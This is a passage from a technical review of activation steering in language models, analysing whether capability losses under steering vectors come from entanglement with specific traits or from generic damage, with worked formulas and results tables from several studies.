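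How the vector is found and applied matters as much as the model. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared methods at strengths that left coherence at exactly 80. In Llama 3.1 8B, the usual difference-of-means vector reached an average trait score of 49.8, while trained vectors applied at constant strength reached about 88. In Qwen2.5 7B, the trained vectors had no such advantage, scoring 70.9 and 73.5 against 74.8 for the difference of means. Their best method, which imitates the effect of a prompt, reached 99.1 in Llama and 87.2 in Qwen.

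In Llama, one steering method produced twice as much of the trait as another at equal coherence. If there were a fixed tradeoff between coherence and these personas, the two methods should have produced roughly equal amounts. So at least half of the apparent coherence loss from difference-of-means steering in Llama is avoidable, and that part can't be evidence of machinery that the trait and coherent writing must share.

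### Hallucination and new facts

Hallucination is repeatedly the exception, and there is a plausible reason for it to be entangled with something useful. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, point out that stating a true fact from after the model's training data is much like stating an invented one, because both require the model to go beyond what it originally learned. They predicted that teaching a model new facts would make it hallucinate more, and tested whether steering could prevent this.

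Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 recent facts, each phrased as 20 different questions and answers, raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%. Steering against hallucination during inference brought the model's hallucination score back to its original level of about 20, but reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%.

This is better evidence of entanglement than most capability losses, because the loss occurred where the theory predicted. The steered model may have become reluctant to state anything it was unsure of, including facts it had only recently learned. But steering also substantially lowered MMLU scores, which test older knowledge, so some of the loss is probably more general. Chen and Arditi steered at all layers, and Izawa and colleagues at only one, which could account for much of the difference in MMLU. A useful control, which they do not report, would be to steer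 the fine-tuned model equally hard in random directions and check whether it loses the new facts faster than the old ones.

### Steering during fine-tuning

Chen and Arditi instead recommend preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it before the model goes into use. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should change the weights less to produce it. In the experiment with new facts, this reduced hallucination to the same level, kept accuracy on the facts at 79% and left the MMLU score intact.

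These MMLU scores reflect how steered training changed the weights. They are weak evidence about entanglement in the running model, because no steering is applied during the test. A vector that severely degrades a model at run time could still be harmless in training if the weights adapt to it.

*Persona Vectors* claimed that preventative steering causes little or no loss on MMLU, but a reader disputed this. The reader objected that steering at a strength of 1 in the evil experiment reduced the evil score from about 90% to 50% but also reduced MMLU from about 58% to 50%, which is a large loss for a method promoted as preserving capabilities.

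One of the paper's authors later described a small test with the evil vector at a strength of 3. The model fine-tuned with steering scored 72.3 on MMLU, nearly the same as the original model's 72.4, while a model fine-tuned without it scored 68.8. Both fine-tuned models learned the task equally well, with their rate of medical mistakes falling from 12% to 4%.

This does not answer the objection, which concerned training data that had pushed the evil score to about 90%. The author's test used correct answers to medical questions, which don't teach a model to be evil. The models probably differed too. Before steering, the fine-tuned model in the objection scored about 58 and the one in the reply scored 68.8. Tang and colleagues measured 58.0% to 62.9% for fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and about 70% for Qwen2.5 7B, so the objection may concern Llama and the reply Qwen.

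Their own runs provide stronger evidence because they used data that did teach the unwanted trait. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any one series across steering strengths from 0 to 3. They tested sycophancy and hallucination but not evil, so an eight-point loss for evil remains possible. If that loss is real, it would be specific to a trait, a model or a dataset rather than a general side effect of preventative steering.

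In some tests, capability scores were even higher with more steering. In the author's medical test, fine-tuning without steering lowered the MMLU score by 3.6 points, and adding steering prevented nearly all of that loss. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on the question-answering dataset FoQA rose from 42.5% to 48.9% as the strength of a persona vector applied during training increased from 1 to 5, averaged over five runs at each setting. The paper suggests that the vector may prevent overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), but leaves open whether the effect is an artifact of the setup.

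### Fifty behaviors

Results from a handful of traits may not generalize. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built steering vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to narcissism to speaking like Marie Curie. Coherence under steering averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 when they prompted a model to adopt the behavior. Topical relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, so the steered model's answers were often off topic.

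These averages make steering look worse than it would be in practice. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, and both scores approached zero at the high end. The averages cover "all trials", so they seem to include strengths that nobody would choose. Prompting has no strength setting, so its scores don't have this problem. Izawa and colleagues found far less damage at moderate steering strengths in the same model.

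Quality fell most for public figures, where it broke down early. These behaviors also had the lowest trait scores under steering, averaging 51.4, compared with 89.1 when the same model was prompted instead. For personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting, at 90.8 versus 87.9. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate someone like Marie Curie convincingly.

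If they are right, steering toward public figures worked poorly because the vector probably captured a figure's way of speaking but not the biography, and turning up the strength to compensate then degraded the text. That failure would have little to do with entanglement. They also steered every behavior at layer 15, which may suit some behaviors much better than others.

In a separate experiment with a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed. The behavior was the same, so the extra damage from small samples may have come from noise in the vector. But the raw difference between the two sets of activations also shrank as the sample grew, so a strength of 8 with a shorter vector may change the activations no more than a strength of 5 with a longer one. Bas and Novak don't report the comparison for vectors of equal length.

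### A table with almost no losses

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured capabilities in six models to check that general damage did not explain their other results. They steered toward and away from three behaviors (preferring immediate rewards, opposing LGBTQ rights, and self-awareness) at a strength of 1.5. They describe performance as "virtually unchanged", with the maximum change "typically below 5%". On MMLU, the maximum change is below 5% in four of the six models.

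| Model | MMLU without steering | Range over six steered runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 to 22.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 |

One of the four models, Gemma, scored 22.0 in every run. That is below chance, so the test could hardly have detected a loss. The other three are all Qwen models. Steering three quite different behaviors in both directions hardly affected their scores, which is a real and useful null result.

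Qwen2.5 7B gained up to 12.3 points. Its unsteered score was 46.1, far below the roughly 70% that Tang and colleagues found for fine-tuned versions of the same model. This suggests that it was not answering in the expected format. Steering may have corrected this in some runs, as *CorrSteer* appears to have done with Gemma.

The table also covers TriviaQA, a test of factual questions without answer options. In all 24 steered runs across the four Qwen models, accuracy matched the unsteered model's to the decimal. Steering that can move MMLU by 12 points should change at least a few answers on another test. It seems more likely that the steering was not in effect when the models answered these questions than that it was and left every score unchanged.

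The remaining model, Llama 2 7B, lost 3.6 to 8.5 points on MMLU in every steered run and up to 3.7 on TriviaQA. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered its MMLU score by 7.3 points when added and by 7.5 when subtracted. An overlap between this vector and the representations the model uses on MMLU could explain both losses, if the model needs its activation along the vector to stay near a normal value. But we would also expect nearly equal losses if the size of the change to the activations mattered more than the concept the vector represents.

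## Would any push of the same size do the same damage?

Steering can damage a capability even when the steering vector and the capability have no direction in common. Normalization can cause this, because a transformer rescales the activation to a standard length before most of its steps. Suppose the activation is (0, 5) and a capability uses the second entry. Dividing by the length, which is 5, gives (0, 1). If steering adds (5, 0), the activation becomes (5, 5), its length is 7.07, and the second entry is 0.71 after normalization. Steering added nothing to that entry, but its normalized value fell by 29% because the first entry now takes up part of the fixed length.

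The behavior and the capability share the normalization step with everything else in the model, so the capability loss is not evidence about this behavior in particular. In an activation with more entries, a push of length 5 in any direction perpendicular to the second entry's axis would have the same effect, and in 4,096 dimensions nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to that axis.

If the steering strength is a, so that steering adds (a, 0), the capability reads

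5/√(25 + a²)

This is 0.98 at a = 1 and 0.93 at a = 2, so doubling a small push nearly quadruples the loss. The sign of a makes no difference. More realistic accounts of generic damage often share these two properties, which suggests a way to test for it.

### Linear gains and quadratic losses

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives both properties from assumptions about the model's last layer. The final activation gives each possible next token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Steering at earlier layers changes the final activation and therefore the scores. The paper defines alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus that of a misaligned one, which ranges from −1 to 1, and helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to a question unrelated to the steered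 behavior.

Their first theorem gives a lower bound on alignment:

alignment ≥ tanh(Δλa/2 + arctanh B₀)

B₀ is the alignment without steering, and λ is how far the final activation moves per unit of steering strength. Moving the final activation by one unit raises the score of every aligned answer by at least a margin Δ relative to every misaligned one. (The printed theorem omits the division by 2, but the proof includes it.) The function tanh is S-shaped, nearly straight in the middle and flat near 1. Unless the model starts out almost entirely misaligned, the bound therefore rises roughly linearly with steering strength and then levels off.

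The second theorem gives an upper bound on helpfulness:

helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·α(1 − ε)(1 + (λσβ)²a²/2))

P₀ is the helpfulness without steering, and σ measures how much the change in score varies between answers. α and β depend on the question, and ε is the small probability left for unlikely tokens. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely tokens. Since a enters only as a², the bound falls quadratically near a = 0.

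An invented example shows where the square comes from. Suppose the correct answer has a 50% probability and two wrong answers have 25% each. Steering raises the score of one wrong answer by x and lowers the other's by x. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so the first wrong answer gains more than the second loses, and the correct answer's probability falls to 47% at x = 0.5 and to 39% at x = 1. Reversing the push only swaps the two wrong answers, so the correct one loses just as much.

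The theorems assume that the final activation moves in proportion to the steering strength and that this movement separates aligned from misaligned answers. They also assume that, on unrelated questions, the movement changes the scores of the likely answers at random, without favoring correct or incorrect ones. In effect, this last assumption is that the steering vector is not entangled with the knowledge the question requires. The second theorem therefore describes what a loss looks like without entanglement, and it can't show that entanglement is absent.

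In the same example, if entanglement caused steering to raise the scores of both wrong answers by 1, the probability of the correct answer would fall from 50% to 27%. Reversing the push would raise it from 50% to 73%.

The second bound is also loose. With P₀ = 0.6, α = 0.25, λσβ = 0.5 and ε = 0, it starts at 86% and stays above the model's actual 60% until the steering strength reaches about 5. In the experiments, a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the behaviors. With these values, the theorem does not imply any loss at a useful strength, and only measurements can show whether there is one.

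Wolf and colleagues steered the pretrained Llama 2 13B toward refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered its chat version in the opposite direction. Alignment followed the S-shaped curve. They also tested the same vectors on questions from three MMLU subjects (international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science). The probability of the correct answer was highest when the steering strength was near zero, and fell roughly as a parabola as the strength increased in either direction.

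They checked the random-noise assumption by measuring how steering changed the scores of the ten most likely tokens relative to the correct answer. The changes were approximately normally distributed, and their spread grew in proportion to the steering strength. But entanglement would shift the average of these changes, and they report estimates of the spread. They also tested only vectors for real behaviors, so the parabola does not show that a random direction would have done as much damage.

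The chat model's results on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, also peaked near zero but were asymmetric. Wolf and colleagues write that their bounds capture this asymmetry. The bound above can't capture it, at least by itself, because a² is the same for positive and negative a.

### Steering in both directions

An asymmetry of this kind can serve as a test for entanglement. The test below is an inference from these results and not something that Wolf and colleagues propose. Let C(a) be a capability score at steering strength a, averaged over many questions. If the score changes smoothly, then for small a it is approximately

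C(a) = C(0) + g·a + k·a²/2

where g is the slope at zero and k is the curvature. Steering equally hard in both directions separates the two:

g·a = [C(a) − C(−a)]/2

k·a²/2 = [C(a) + C(−a)]/2 − C(0)

If steering by +a and −a does equal damage, the slope is zero and the whole loss comes from curvature. If the capability improves in one direction and worsens in the other, that suggests a specific link between it and the vector. This test requires averaging over many questions, because even random noise helps on some and hurts on others.

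Suppose one vector changes a benchmark score by −a² points and another changes it by −2a − a² points.

| Steering strength a | First vector: −a² | Second vector: −2a − a² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | −25 | −15 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 5 | −25 | −35 |

At a = 1, the two vectors cause losses of 1 and 3 points. Steering at −1 as well shows that their curvature is the same and that the second vector's extra 2 points come from a slope. Without the measurement at −1, the second vector might just seem more disruptive. At a = 5, the slope accounts for only 10 of the 35 points the second vector loses, and reversing the vector no longer produces a gain. The test therefore works best with weak steering, where losses are small and hard to measure. Large losses like those from the refusal clamp on Phi-3 Mini are easy to measure, but the expansion may no longer hold at such strengths.

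A loss caused by curvature may still depend on the direction of the push. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered Llama 2 7B's MMLU score by about 7 points whether it was added or subtracted. Its slope term is only 0.1 points, so curvature accounts for practically the whole loss. The loss is generic only if random vectors of the same length also lower the score by about 7 points. If they lowered it by only 1 point, most of the loss would depend on the direction, even though the slope is almost zero.

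The slope needs the same comparison with random directions. Its average over all random directions is zero, because every direction is as likely as its opposite, but any single direction will have some slope by chance. A steering vector's slope is evidence of a specific link only if it is well outside the range of these chance slopes. Random directions test whether the vector's meaning matters at all, whereas the philosophy-feature control in Phi-3 Mini uses a second behavior to test whether refusal is unusual among meaningful vectors.

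Normalization can also produce a slope without any overlap. Suppose the activation is normally (1, 5) instead of (0, 5), so that the capability reads 0.98. Adding (1, 0) lowers this to 0.93 and subtracting (1, 0) raises it to 1, even though the capability still doesn't read the first entry. This can happen whenever ordinary text already has a component along the steering vector. Researchers should therefore measure this component first and choose random directions along which ordinary text has a component of about the same size.

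### The off-manifold account

Xu and colleagues, who attribute the loss to activations leaving the manifold, calculated preference and utility from matched pairs of answers. For a request to review a restaurant, one answer might be favorable (A₊) and the other unfavorable (A₋). They treat the probability of each answer as a product:

P(A₊) = P(u)·P(p₊)

P(A₋) = P(u)·P(p₋)

P(u) is the probability that the model does the task properly, whichever way it leans. P(p₊) and P(p₋) describe the leaning and add up to 1. The two measures follow from this:

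preference log-odds = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility log-odds = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

In an invented example, the favorable review has a probability of 6% and the unfavorable one 2%, so the odds are 3 to 1 for preference and 8 to 92 for utility. If steering changes the probabilities to 3% and 0.3%, the preference odds rise to 10 to 1, but the utility odds fall to 3.3 to 96.7.

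This definition of utility is narrow. It counts only the two prepared answers, so a model that writes a different but equally good review loses utility. It also doesn't measure performance on an unrelated task such as MMLU, so a drop in utility is not a capability loss in the usual sense.

The formula for damage is a "validity" factor D(a), which stands for how well the later layers can still decode the activation. For positive a it is

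D(a) = (1 + (a − a₊)²/L₊)^(−p₊)

and for negative a it has the same form with its own three constants. Here a₊ is the strength at which the line of steered activations meets the manifold. L₊ sets how far steering can go past that point before decoding suffers, and p₊ sets how steeply validity then falls. The two measures become

preference log-odds = (s·a + c)·D(a) + b

utility log-odds = c′·D(a) + b′

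The number s measures the overlap between the steering vector and the direction for the preference, and b, b′, c and c′ are constants. When steering is weak, preference therefore rises linearly with steering strength, until the decline in D(a) outweighs the rise.

Xu and colleagues fitted these formulas to results for psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. For steering vectors, the curves accounted for 93% to 99% of the variation in preference and 97% to 99% of the variation in utility. The curves fit results for fine-tuned weights about as well, which suggests that different ways of changing a model produce similarly shaped curves.

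But the formula for utility has no term like s·a. Xu and colleagues leave it out because they take steering vectors for a preference to be approximately perpendicular to the direction for utility. That term would show a specific link, so by leaving it out they assume there is none. The products above also assume that preference and utility are independent, so a good fit can't prove that they are.

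As written, the formula is flexible enough to imitate a specific link, so its fit doesn't seem to count even as indirect evidence against one. It has eight free parameters, including separate constants for positive and negative steering, and its curve can peak away from zero. If subtracting a vector raised utility and adding it lowered utility, the formula could match this by placing the manifold at a negative strength.

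A good fit doesn't establish that there is a manifold either. The normalization example contains no manifold, but its reading, 5/√(25 + a²), equals (1 + a²/25)^(−1/2), which is exactly D(a) with a₊ = 0, L₊ = 25 and p₊ = 1/2.

On the off-manifold account, two pushes of the same length could do different amounts of damage even without entanglement, if one runs along the manifold and the other leaves it. A steering vector made from differences between real activations may run partly along the manifold, while a direction chosen at random from the whole space will mostly point away from it. So a behavior's vector could do less damage than a random one of the same length and still be entangled with a capability. A fairer control would use random directions that also come from real activations.

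### A common threshold

Comparing vectors of equal length is informative even without random directions. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of making steering vectors for Gemma-2-2B, including the usual difference of means, the direction of a single SAE feature, and their own method, which combines several features. They rescaled every vector to length 1, so the steering strength equals the length of the push.

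With all four methods, perplexity on ordinary web text began to rise clearly at a steering strength of about 40. Scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, stayed close to normal below about 50, fell steeply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. The threshold of 40 applies only to this model and layer.

We would expect a common threshold if damage depended mainly on the size of the push. But each perplexity curve averages over nine target behaviors, and each benchmark curve over only three (anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories). Steering toward one behavior could do much more damage than steering toward another without the averages showing it. Below the threshold, single SAE features also raised perplexity more than the other methods did, so direction seems to matter somewhat, at least with weak steering.

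The accuracy scores near zero don't fit the random-noise theory. If strong steering only added noise to the scores of the possible answers, the model would guess, and its accuracy would settle at 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Wolf and colleagues did see accuracy settle near 25%, but in that test they compared only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, so a model that had stopped giving letters altogether would still score about 25%. In Soo and colleagues' experiments, the text was "absurdly incoherent" at strengths above 150, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

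At low strengths, three of the four methods slightly raised scores on MMLU-Pro. Soo and colleagues suggest that weak steering may act as helpful noise, much as adding noise during fine-tuning can improve a model. If so, reversing the vectors should help about as much, because noise has no preferred direction. They did not investigate further, and with only ten questions per subject area, the gains may be due to chance.

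### Twenty-three methods

Yang and colleagues did reverse their vectors, as part of a much larger comparison called SteerScope. It covers 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of them steer activations, two are kinds of prompt, and two are kinds of fine-tuning. The target behavior is always to bring one of 500 concepts into the answer. The training data for each concept are 72 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, but only one contains the concept.

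A judge model scores how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2. Yang and colleagues use eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, relevance to the instruction, MMLU, mathematics, social bias and refusals. They divide each loss by the range of its scale and average the eleven results into a composite, so 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the range.

They found that no activation method in either model produced both stronger expression of the concept and a smaller composite side effect than a prompt written for that concept. The strongest alternative was the method that Heyman and Vandeputte designed to imitate a prompt, here applied at every layer. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

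Weighting eleven measures equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues also drew a million random sets of weights. The prompt remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, it remained unbeaten in 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. This is a modest achievement, because the rival method still expresses the concept more strongly than the prompt does, though with greater side effects.

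The table shows results for five of the methods on English instructions, with 50 concepts for each. All values are changes on scales from 0 to 2.

| | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance loss | 2B: fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance loss | 9B: fluency loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Same fixed prompt for every concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
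| Imitation of a prompt, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Random control | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The last row does not rule out generic damage, because vectors applied at similar strengths can differ in length. In the smaller model, steering with the difference of means lowered relevance by 0.27 points, while the random vector lowered it by only 0.01 at a slightly higher strength (1.0 against 0.8). Yang and colleagues made the random vector by splitting the training examples into two random groups and subtracting the mean activations. Those means are nearly the same, so the vector is probably very short unless they rescaled it, and they don't report its length.

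The choice of strength also favors the random vector. For every method, Yang and colleagues picked the strength with the best combined score for concept expression, relevance and fluency. A random vector hardly expresses the concept at any strength, so its best score tends to come from a strength that leaves the text intact. The row therefore shows that an arbitrary vector does not produce the concept, but not how much damage an equally large push would do. If the vectors were matched in length, this would be close to the control needed to test the off-manifold account, because the random vector comes from real activations.

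Results in other languages show more clearly that the damage depends on more than the size of the push. Yang and colleagues gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and kept each method's steering strength the same. When they steered the smaller model with the difference of means, the concept gain stayed at 0.31, but the losses more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.61 for relevance and from 0.26 to 0.58 for fluency. The vectors may carry something particular to English, which would be a specific link, or the model's command of the other languages may be weaker and easier to disturb, which is compatible with generic damage.

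Generic damage should also affect many abilities at once, so methods that do badly on one measure should do badly on the others. Yang and colleagues found that the methods' rankings were fairly consistent across measures in the larger model but mixed in the smaller one. They suggest that the larger model solves harder problems that draw on several overlapping abilities, and that steering disrupts what those abilities share. A simpler explanation is that some methods push harder than others and so do more damage on every measure.

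Some gains from weak steering vanished or turned into losses in the reversal test, which used MMLU and the smaller model. By the slope test above, such reversals suggest a specific link rather than helpful noise. They do not directly contradict Soo and colleagues, who steered at a different layer and saw the gains on MMLU-Pro.

Yang and colleagues show the result only as a plot for one model, and they looked at interventions that had already produced a gain. A gain due to chance will usually vanish with the reversed vector, just as it would on a different set of questions. A gain that turns into a clear loss is harder to explain by chance. Even then, the link may not involve knowledge, because steering can also change which answer letter the model prefers.

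The link may not involve any particular concept either. If the plotted scores average over many concepts, as the study's other MMLU results do, links specific to each concept should mostly cancel out. A slope that remains after averaging would suggest that the vectors have something in common. This is plausible because all the positive examples came from one template, which asked for answers that included the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent".

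### The behavior without the push

Prompting produces the target behavior without adding a vector to the model's activations, which change only through the model's own processing of the text. The drop in capability under prompting therefore estimates how much the behavior itself reduces capability. If steering produces the same amount of the behavior but reduces capability more, the extra loss comes from the intervention.

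The fixed prompt was an instruction to work in the concept even where it made no sense. The larger model did so about as much as with the best activation method. Relevance fell by 0.51 points, more than under any other method in the table, while fluency improved slightly. So a large loss of relevance can come from the behavior itself. For example, an answer about tax law that keeps returning to baking is less relevant whatever method produced it.

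Fluency is different because neither prompt lowered it by more than 0.04 points in either model. The difference of means lowered it by 0.26 in the smaller model and 0.14 in the larger, even though it produced much less of the concept, so nearly all of this loss must come from the push. Comparing the vector with prompts can't show whether the cause is the size of the push or something else the vector carries, such as a link to sentence structure. Testing this would require pushes of the same length in random directions.

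A prompt is less useful as a comparison on MMLU, because the model can leave the prompted behavior inactive there, as it can when prompted to refuse. A better comparison would require the behavior and the capability in the same text. For example, the model could solve a math problem while talking about baking, once with a prompt and once with steering strong enough to make it mention baking as much. SteerScope includes free-response math problems, but it scores concept expression only on other instructions.

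## Which other behaviors change when one is steered?

A lower benchmark score is weak evidence of what caused it. Changes in tone and content can be more informative because they take many forms. If one vector makes a model give more examples and an equally large push from another makes it give fewer, the size of the push can't explain the difference.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early attempt to map such changes, tested 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 hardly affected MMLU scores for any feature. But moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Steering a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while steering one about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9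 points.

The abortion feature did not appear to be active in text about immigration, so its label did not predict this effect. The study covered 29 features out of millions, so it could show that such effects exist but not how common they are.

### Measuring 67 behaviors

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, worked on a much larger scale, with 67 behaviors that included empathy, humor, fixing code with the smallest possible change, and refusing borderline requests. For each behavior, they made a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and tested whether steering with it changed that behavior. Between 47 and 52 vectors passed in each of three models. They kept the remaining behaviors only as outcomes to measure.

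They then looked for the widest range of strengths over which each vector did not degrade the text. Every sampled answer had to pass a check for repetition, and its perplexity, measured with the unsteered model, could be at most 20% above normal. In Gemma-3-4B, the largest strength that passed was between 0.8% and 6% of the length of a typical activation, depending on the vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was between 30% and 80%. Because the ranges differ so much, effect sizes are comparable only within a model.

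Ong and colleagues used six sets of 16 prompts because a behavior can change only where it has a chance to appear. A question about a bug, for example, gives a model little occasion to show empathy. The sets covered ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight"), coding problems, questions about a document, angry or upset users, creative writing, and requests that might be harmful.

The model answered each prompt four times at each of five evenly spaced strengths. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. They averaged the slopes of the 96 lines and multiplied by w, the width of the range:

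Δ = w · (average slope)

Suppose the score for giving examples rises by 10 points per unit of strength, and the range runs from −0.02 to 0.02. Then w is 0.04 and Δ is 0.4 points. (These numbers are invented.)

Each model has more than 3,000 pairs of one steered behavior and one other measured behavior. With the usual 5% threshold, more than 150 pairs would look significant by chance. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep false positives to about 5% of the pairs counted as significant.

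| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviors steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median significant effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance explained by the strongest pattern | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Variance explained by answer length | 11% | 17% | 19% |

On average, steering one behavior significantly changed 22 to 33 others, though some steering vectors changed far fewer. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) changed 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed only 9. The largest side effect in that model came from the vector for explaining the policy behind a refusal, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

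The scores depend on the judge model, but a second judge from another model family ranked the answers it rescored almost identically (correlation 0.93). Agreement with people is less certain, since one of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviors and the first judge's ranking met the study's own standard on only four of those behaviors.

### Why generic damage is a poor explanation

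Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. The median significant effect is roughly 30 times as large. The comparison covers only six cases and one random seed, and random directions made from real activations would be a tougher test. But if the strength of the push were what mattered, these random directions should have changed the scores more.

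The straight lines provide another reason, which Ong and colleagues don't mention. They are fitted over steering strengths that extend equally far on both sides of zero, so quadratic losses like those Wolf and colleagues derived cancel out of the slope, which is the part that suggests a specific link. For example, if steering at strength a lowers the score by a² points, the scores at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are −4, −1, 0, −1 and −4, and the best line through them is flat.

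The content of the changes also matters, because there is no obvious reason why disrupting a model's activations would make it add worked examples to its answers or start explaining its policies.

It is harder to tell which behaviors are linked, because the size of an effect depends much more on the behavior measured than on the behavior steered. The measured behavior alone accounts for 34% to 49% of the variation in size, and the steered behavior for 5% to 15%. Some behaviors change easily under many vectors. If example-giving rises under most vectors, its rise under one of them is weak evidence of a special link to the behavior that vector steers.

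### Elaborate and terse answers

Most of the variation follows one pattern. It assigns a number p to each steered behavior and a number q to each measured one, and predicts the effect by multiplying them:

Δ ≈ p · q

For example, initiative might have a p of 2 and minimal answers a p of −2, while example-giving has a q of 0.4. Steering toward initiative should then raise example-giving by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 points, and steering toward minimal answers should lower it by the same amount. In the real data, q places behaviors on a scale from terse to elaborate, with negative values for minimal answers and punchy advertising copy and positive values for initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching.

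The pattern explains about 64% of the variance in all three models, but that figure gives large effects more weight. Between 43% and 50% of the significant effects come mostly from sources other than the pattern, and at least 80% keep their sign after it is removed. In the two Gemma models, most of the effect on core safety behaviors such as refusal lies outside the pattern.

Any tendency of the judge to score longer answers higher doesn't explain which behaviors change. Ong and colleagues predicted each effect from how much the vector lengthened answers and how strongly the measured behavior's score normally depends on length. These predictions explained at most 19% of the variance, and the pattern became slightly stronger when they adjusted every score for answer length. Length is still clearly related to elaboration, since the vectors with the highest p lengthen answers the most, with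 a correlation of at least 0.93.

### Coupling by meaning

A terse answer has less room for examples, whatever happens inside the model. Some of the 67 behaviors are also near opposites by definition, such as answering only what the user asked and volunteering more. If steering toward the first reduces the second, the definitions alone explain the change, so it isn't evidence about the model's internals.

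Ong and colleagues used text from the unsteered models to test whether overlapping definitions produced the pattern. If so, the same scores should move together in that text too, but the strongest pattern there explains only 9% to 10% of the variance. They also identified pairs of behaviors that almost never score high in the same answer. These pairs made up 12% to 17% of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs.

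These results make it unlikely that the judge's definitions alone created the pattern, but they are weaker evidence against coupling by meaning in general. Unsteered answers may not vary much in how elaborate they are, which would make it hard to detect a correlation with other behaviors. The second test catches only strict opposites, so it would miss looser connections, such as the tendency of short answers to leave out examples.

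A more direct check is to ask for the behavior in words and see whether the same things change. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* with 12 styles common in chatbot prompts. They gave three models the topic of a conversation and added one sentence, such as "Please be concise in your response." A judge model compared each answer with one written without that sentence and picked the one that showed more of a given trait. A win rate of 50% means the sentence made no difference to that trait.

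Answers from models told to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Ong and colleagues cite this result as a side effect of activation steering, but the experiment used no steering vectors. So if a vector for concision also makes a model seem less expert, the loss need not come from the change to the model's activations or from anything accidental in the vector.

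Cho and colleagues conclude that styles are "deeply entangled", but their win rates can't establish that the styles share mechanisms inside the model. Concision and expertise might well do so, since a prompt also works by changing activations. However, the judge may equally be treating detail as a sign of expertise, as many readers would.

If the meanings of two traits make them incompatible, no method should be able to produce both. Cho and colleagues tried to restore the lost trait either by asking for both traits in the prompt or by keeping the original prompt and adding a steering vector for the lost trait. Each cell below gives the win rate for the requested trait, then for the lost one.

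| Requested trait, lost trait | Original prompt | Prompt for both | Original prompt plus vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise, expert (Llama 3 8B) | 81%, 28% | 48%, 71% | 37%, 66% |
| Curious, empathetic (Llama 3 8B) | 82%, 44% | 93%, 88% | 94%, 82% |
| Polite, efficient (Qwen3 8B) | 70%, 44% | 98%, 64% | 96%, 46% |

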